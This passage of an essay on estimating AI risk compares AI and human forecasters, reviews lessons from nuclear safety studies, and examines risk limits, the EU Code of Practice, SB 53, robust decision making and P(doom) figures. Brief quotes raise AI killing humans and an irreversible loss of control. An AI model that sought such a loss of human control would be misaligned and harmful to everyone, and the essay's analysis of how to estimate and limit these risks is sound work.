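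Live contests provide better evidence because humans and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team had trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25, and in summer by 0.26, which is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In another Metaculus contest, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

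Together, these results leave little doubt that the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. AIRO's questions are different, and it uses ordinary models with a search tool, whereas specialist companies built most of the leading forecasting systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts the ordinary models about six months behind those systems. He also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when FRI tested them about a year earlier. AIRO's estimates that assume faster AI progress are conditional in this way, so they are probably less reliable than its other figures.

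AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as people have. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over to catastrophes?

If accurate forecasters tended to give similar estimates of existential risk, we'd have some reason to prefer their estimates. For the 2022 tournament, FRI sorted participants by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. We therefore can't determine whether the risk is 1% or 6% by picking out the best short-term forecasters.

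This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions. The participants' accuracy may have been too similar for 38 questions to distinguish skill from luck. But more questions of the same kind wouldn't show whose long-term view of AI is better, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If two people expect the same things by 2030 and disagree only about what happens afterward, no result before 2030 can favor either of them.

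The Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, that tenfold error worsens their score by only 0.00008 on average. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a comparison in which an AI system scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions and the superforecasters' median was 0.111. That difference of 0.003 is about 37 times the penalty for the tenfold error. A forecaster could therefore match the superforecasters on ForecastBench while getting every small probability wrong by a factor of ten. The log score's average penalty for the error is larger, at 0.014, but it would still take hundreds of such questions to notice.

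People seem to struggle with small probabilities. In a tournament-related survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and many experts already had an opinion. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect, such as a factor of a thousand, would completely change the estimates. FRI could test this by randomly giving LEAP's experts one format or the other.

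Good calibration on average can also hide errors in a particular field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts and market contracts. Their probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The short-term record is still relevant in one way, because estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress until 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, the experts' overall figure of 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. Someone who concludes from the record that this chance is about 60% would raise the overall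 figure to 3.4%, even if they accept the experts' other estimates. That is a moderate correction, and the 1% and 5% estimates remain untested.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for half a century and now have some results. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, examined two American reactors in detail. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000.

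In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's general method, including its event trees and fault trees. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it found the error bounds "greatly understated", partly because of how the study handled failures with a common cause. If two safety systems each fail 1% of the time, the chance that both fail can be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, depending on how closely the failures are linked. When Rasmussen's team didn't know where in such a range the true value lay, it often took the geometric mean, here 1 in 1,000, as a convenient compromise that wasn't based on evidence about how the systems behave.

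The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in that time was about 2.5% at the study's central estimate and about 15% at its upper bound.

Since then, reactors worldwide have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and there have been two more major accidents, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The central estimate implies one core melt in that time, and the upper bound implies about seven. If the central estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so five cores have melted in all, and the chance of five or more would be only 0.4%. But that figure is misleading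 because one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was also of a very different design from those in the study. The central estimate was probably several times too low, but the upper bound has held up reasonably well.

It took decades to learn even that much, and AI systems change too quickly to repeat the exercise. The Lewis group concluded that the bounds were too narrow by examining how the team had produced them, without waiting for accidents. Reviewers of an AI risk model can do the same, and for the worst outcomes this is more useful than a score that nobody will be able to compute.

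The study's findings about the sources of risk were more useful than its headline number. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident began with minor equipment faults, including a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading the situation. After the Lewis review, the commission began to analyze precursors, which are smaller incidents that could have led to a core melt if something else had also gone wrong. Precursors happen often enough to check a model against.

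LEAP already includes a question of roughly this kind about AI. Its experts give a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens by 2050, they think it's as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that year. One such question is too little evidence to tell much about anyone's judgment. A few dozen questions, covering different kinds of incident and different years, would give AI risk modelers a record they could score within a decade.

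## Using wide estimates in decisions

Nobody deciding this year whether to release an AI system can wait decades for a scoring record. They have to use the estimates they have, and when an estimate is wide, the decision can depend on which figure they take from it. Suppose a bank sets a limit of $100 million on annual fraud losses and checks it against the short fraud model. (The bank's figures are still fictitious.)

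| Statistic | Value | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | $10 million | Yes |
| Mean | $189 million | No |
| 95th percentile | $540 million | No |
| Chance of exceeding $100 million | 17% | Depends on the chance the bank will accept |

The bank should choose between the median and the mean before anyone runs the model. Otherwise, a manager who wants the bank to pass can accurately quote the median, while one who wants a bigger security budget can accurately quote the mean.

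Whether to use the mean, the median, or the chance of exceeding a limit depends mostly on who bears the losses. An insurer that covers hundreds of banks with unrelated losses needs the mean, because its good and bad cases average out. A single bank with $100 million in reserve should care more about the 17% chance that its losses exceed that reserve. If the bank buys insurance for everything above $100 million, its mean loss falls to about $30 million, and the insurer takes on the other $159 million. The median suits very few decisions about rare disasters, because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are.

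A usable risk limit needs both an amount and a probability, such as "no more than a 5% chance of losing over $100 million in a year".

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries write limits in roughly this form. Besides the aviation rule of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a pair of limits from British nuclear regulation. A plant's risk is unacceptable if its chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. For risks between two such limits, many industries apply a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

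Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter about large accidents. Their limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer, so under this rule one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much worse than 100 accidents that kill 10 each.

These limits look more scientific than they are. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically compared costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so an AI company looking for a precedent could choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

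The total risk a limit allows also depends on whether it applies to each scenario or to all of them together. US rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the total. But if an AI company applies a 1% limit to each scenario and then divides its three scenarios into nine, it triples the total risk it allows.

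### From a risk limit to a test score

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a system can do, not for how much harm it may cause. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the companies' published thresholds for hacking and found them full of undefined words like "meaningful" and "significant". A few contained numbers. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and a 2023 draft from OpenAI used a doubling of an operator's productivity, a threshold the company later dropped. The thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities.

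Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk model to derive the capability threshold from a risk limit. In the earlier example of criminals who telephone a bank, the expected loss with AI was $150 million multiplied by the chance of passing the voice check. If a regulator lets an AI system add at most $30 million a year to the $1.5 million baseline, the limit is $31.5 million, so callers could pass up to 21% of the time. The capability threshold is the score on a voice-cloning test that corresponds to a 21% pass rate. If criminals might make three times as many attempts as expected, setting the threshold at a 7% pass rate would keep losses within the limit.

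Fixing the limit first prevents a company from looking at its result and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But it moves the pressure to the estimate, which is easy to push down when so many of its inputs are judgments. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that none of them can see how their answer affects the total. That would make manipulation harder, but it would also break the links between one person's answers. Mixing respondents in Froolow's survey broke these links and badly distorted the results.

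Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For example, a company that exceeds a limit could be required to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This seems right for now, though a limit that only informs decisions is easy to ignore. A company that proceeds despite exceeding a limit should at least have to publish its reasons.

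### A Bayesian network for the limit

Jackson and colleagues want to replace the vague wording of companies' thresholds with a Bayesian network. They break a threshold into variables, such as how convincing AI-written messages are and how well email filters work. Each variable has a few possible states, with probabilities from tests, incident data and experts. The last variable is the risk, with states such as "low" and "intolerable", and its probabilities change whenever new evidence arrives.

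Their case study is phishing. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-personalized messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Those two figures are enough for a very small network if we invent the performance of the filter:

| | Ordinary message | AI-personalized message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets past the filter | 10% | 30% |
| Recipient then clicks | 12% | 54% |
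| Clicks per message sent | 1.2% | 16.2% |

If 20% of phishing messages are AI-personalized, 4.2% of all messages lead to a click. If the company's limit is 5%, it will exceed that limit once the personalized share reaches about 25%, so that share is the number to watch. The network can also calculate the chance that a message was personalized given that an employee clicked on it, which is 77%. It can also estimate the effect of a response. If the personalized share rises to 60%, clicks reach 10.2%, but a filter that stops 90% of personalized messages would reduce them to 3.7%.

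Jackson and colleagues' phishing network is only an illustration and produces no risk figure. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities it would need. The better reason to prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation is that they let analysts reason backward from an outcome. Jackson and colleagues also prefer them partly because they think simulation typically needs historical data, which is less convincing because SaferAI runs its simulations largely on experts' judgments, and a network needs judgments too.

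The network can't supply the 5% either. Jackson and colleagues call the definition of intolerable risk a societal question, not a statistical one.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, which developers can choose to sign. Signatories have to:

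- write scenarios for each systemic risk, then model and estimate the risk;
- define tiers of risk and criteria for what is acceptable, and justify them;
- describe the safeguards that each tier would require;
- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far;
- add safeguards and repeat the assessment if the risk is unacceptable.

The timing estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and signatories must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the tiers should include safety margins.

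The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the term, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report. The developer also chooses the acceptance criteria, so two companies with identical estimates could reach opposite decisions if one compared its limit with the median and the other with the 95th percentile.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves even more open. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a set amount of computing power must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

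The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't specify what probability counts as material, or how to estimate one. Because the definition covers only single incidents, a year of AI-assisted fraud could cost $100 billion without meeting it, if the losses came from millions of separate thefts.

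SB 53 requires a developer to explain its approach to thresholds and then do what it said it would do. This is weaker than Jackson and colleagues' description of the law as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

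Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would settle who chooses the limits, but it would not address scenarios that nobody modeled.

### Ranking safeguards and certifying safety

Missing scenarios matter less for ranking safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe. Suppose a bank's model covers only telephone fraud and leaves out criminals who hijack customers' phone accounts. The bank wants expected losses below $20 million a year, and it can buy either a better voice check or a system that freezes suspicious transfers faster.

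| Expected annual loss | Now | Better voice check | Faster freezes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone fraud (in the model) | $60 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Hijacked accounts (not in the model) | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| True total | $70 million | $25 million | $35 million |

The model correctly ranks the voice check first. But it estimates losses with the voice check at $15 million, within the $20 million limit, when they are really $25 million. To certify that losses are below the limit, the bank would need evidence that losses from everything outside the model add up to less than $5 million, and the model can't provide that.

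Even the ranking can fail if a safeguard changes what happens outside the model. Suppose the better voice check drives criminals to hijack phone accounts instead, and those losses rise to $35 million. The total with the voice check is then $50 million, and faster freezes would have been the better purchase because they stop stolen money however the criminal got in. Before trusting a ranking, a modeler should ask whether any safeguard mainly moves the problem somewhere else.

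### Robust decision making

When people can't agree on a model, they can look for an option that does tolerably well under all the models they take seriously. This is the idea behind robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped develop at RAND. Model averaging requires weights on the rival models at the start, whereas analysts using robust decision making put off arguing about weights until they know which disagreements affect the choice.

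Suppose a company has a new AI system that is very good at hacking (all figures in this example are invented). It first lists its options: release the system now with safeguards, give trusted defenders four months with it before release, or withhold it. Releasing now brings $6 billion of benefits in the first year, and releasing after four months brings $4 billion. Giving defenders early access halves the damage from criminals' use of this system or any similar one.

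Next, the company works out how each option would do under many combinations of assumptions. A real analysis might run thousands of combinations on a computer, including models with different structures. This example uses two values for each of three disputed assumptions: how much damage unrestricted misuse would do, how much of it the safeguards stop, and whether a rival releases a similar system without safeguards. If a rival does, criminals use the rival's system, and the company's safeguards make no difference. The last three columns show benefits minus damage, in billions of dollars.

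| Damage from unrestricted misuse | Safeguards stop | Rival releases | Release now | Defenders first | Withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | 95% | No | 5.8 | 3.9 | 0 |
| $5 billion | 50% | No | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| $50 billion | 95% | No | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| $50 billion | 50% | No | −19 | −8.5 | 0 |
| $5 billion | Either | Yes | 1 | 1.5 | −5 |
| $50 billion | Either | Yes | −44 | −21 | −50 |

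The company then looks for the conditions in which each option fails. Regret, a common measure, is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same row. Withholding has a regret of $29 billion in the last row, because the rival's system arrives and nobody has prepared. Releasing now has a regret of $23 billion in that row and $19 billion in the fourth. "Defenders first" never has a regret above $8.5 billion, and it fails badly only when misuse would be very damaging, the safeguards are weak, and no rival is about to release anything.

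The company can use this to revise the option, giving defenders the system first and releasing it to the public only if outside testers find that the safeguards stop about 95% of misuse. This improves the result in the fourth row from −8.5 to 0. The new plan gives up some benefits when weak safeguards would have done little harm, but if the testers are right, its largest regret is only $4 billion.

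The final step uses probabilities again, but to answer a much narrower question. If the company can't arrange the outside test, misuse could do $50 billion of damage, and no rival is close, then "defenders first" is better than withholding only if the chance of weak safeguards is below 24%. People who disagree about almost everything else may be able to agree on whether that chance is above or below 24%.

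The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If unrestricted misuse could do $500 billion of damage, safeguards that stop 95% of it would still allow $25 billion, and a release that passed the test would be a mistake. An analyst who leaves out the $500 billion case because it seems far-fetched has made an unstated judgment about probability.

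Another worry is that releasing looks better in the rows with a rival because someone else is going to be reckless. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

### Imprecise probabilities and precaution

Another approach is to admit that a single probability claims too much and use a range of them. Suppose the company can say only that the chance of weak safeguards is somewhere between 10% and 40%. If misuse could do $50 billion of damage and no rival is close, the expected results of its original options, in billions of dollars, are:

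| | 10% chance of weak safeguards | 40% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 1.3 | −5.5 |
| Defenders first | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worse than "defenders first" across the whole range, so the company can rule it out without settling on a number. Whether "defenders first" or withholding is better depends on where in the range the true value lies. A cautious company might choose the option whose worst expected result is best, which here means withholding.

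One objection is that the ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single number would be. Nobody can explain why it should start at 10% rather than 7%, yet at 6% releasing now would be the best option. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem with a pair of bets. One loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it's false, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone who puts the claim's probability between 10% and 80%, and judges each bet by its worst expected result, will turn down both. A defender can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them together. But companies and governments rarely know which decisions are coming next, so this answer doesn't fully solve the problem.

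Precautionary limits depend less on probability. A strict version would forbid any release that could plausibly cause a catastrophe until the developer shows that it won't. The European Commission's Code is less strict and recognizes the importance of precaution where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The argument for precaution is strongest when the harm is irreversible, as in an epidemic, because a company that waits too long can still release the system later.

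But withholding the system can also lead to a catastrophe, and in the last row of the release table it is the worst of the three options. A rule against every action that might end in disaster would forbid both releasing the system and withholding it. To avoid this, the rule has to exclude possibilities that are too remote, and deciding which ones are too remote requires estimating their probability.

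Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by adding a safety margin to a numerical limit, with a larger margin for severe and irreversible harm. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, mix probabilities with absolute requirements for the worst events. However, AI developers have no blueprint on which to base such firm guarantees.

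### Quoting a probability of doom

In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". People in the field call this kind of figure a "P(doom)". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that several prominent researchers supported the warning. Other writers objected to the number.

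Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. When an Anthropic team leader puts the risk at 10%, most people assume this is an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's. But epidemiologists have past outbreaks to study, and nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs. He objects to announcing them to the public, who could be warned without a number.

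Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the extinction figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and notes that estimates range from 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive to over 95% for Yudkowsky. She adds that averaging many baseless numbers only produces one baseless number. She is right about errors that everyone shares, but averaging does reduce errors that differ from person to person.

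In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what purpose such an estimate serves. He suggests that many predictions are small talk or bids for attention, and that even an accurate one may not help. His example is a computer company that carefully forecast demand for computing power but never considered whether people would get it from the company's mainframes or from laptops. He is more favorable to forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which we can check and from which we may learn something about larger ones.

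The best defence of publishing numbers is that leaving them out is worse. Chivers quotes Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Some readers will take that to mean 1% and others 40%, and they may all think they agree with him. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It's worth buying if that chance is above 1%. Anyone who supports or opposes the purchase on these grounds is implicitly judging whether the chance is above 1%, and others can see and dispute that judgment only if it's given as a number.

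Explicit claims are also easier to correct. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and, a few lines later, gives the deadline as 2030. Any reader can spot the mistake because the original named a period. Readers could not have checked the date against a vaguer claim such as "AI may soon kill us all".

But the critics are right about Hubinger's post. "More than 10%" covers both 11% and 95%, and the post gave no steps that anyone could dispute. Carlsmith's 5% was just as subjective, but reviewers could dispute it premise by premise. Gold's advice to drop the number wouldn't fix the false authority, because an unexplained warning from the same person would have just as much. It would be better to keep the number and add the reasoning.

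Governments can also get some useful numbers without agreeing on a probability. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Two people can agree on what a particular attack would cost even if one thinks it is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

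### What to publish with an estimate

Readers can only use or dispute an estimate if they know what it measures, where the inputs came from and what is missing. For the short fraud model, the minimum would look something like this:

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Question | One bank's losses to AI-assisted fraud in 2027, in 2026 dollars, including fraud that would have happened without AI |
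| Decision and limit | Whether to buy a better voice check; no more than a 5% chance of losing over $100 million, set before the model was run |
| Result | Median $10 million, mean $189 million, 90% interval $185,000 to $540 million, 17% chance of exceeding the limit |
| Source of the inputs | One expert's ranges for attempts, success rate and average loss; no record of the expert's calibration |
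| Dependence | Inputs independent; with correlations of 0.5, the mean is $3.6 billion and the chance of exceeding the limit is 25% |
| Rival models | None built |
| Left out | Hijacked phone accounts and criminals' reactions to new checks; no allowance for either |
| Computation | One million samples; standard error of the mean about 2% |
| Version and review | Version 1, December 2026; review if staff record more than 10,000 attempts in a month |

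If there are rival models or several experts, readers should also see each one's results, any weights used to combine them, and whether an AI simulated any of the experts.

Most people will read only the headline, so it has to include the main warning. The bank could summarize this table as "There is at least a 17% chance that fraud will cost the bank more than $100 million next year, judging by one expert's estimates and leaving out some kinds of fraud." The "at least" is safe only if the expert's ranges aren't too high, so a careful bank would write "about 17%, and probably more" instead. "Fraud will cost the bank $10 million" would be a bad summary because it leaves out the chance of a much larger loss.
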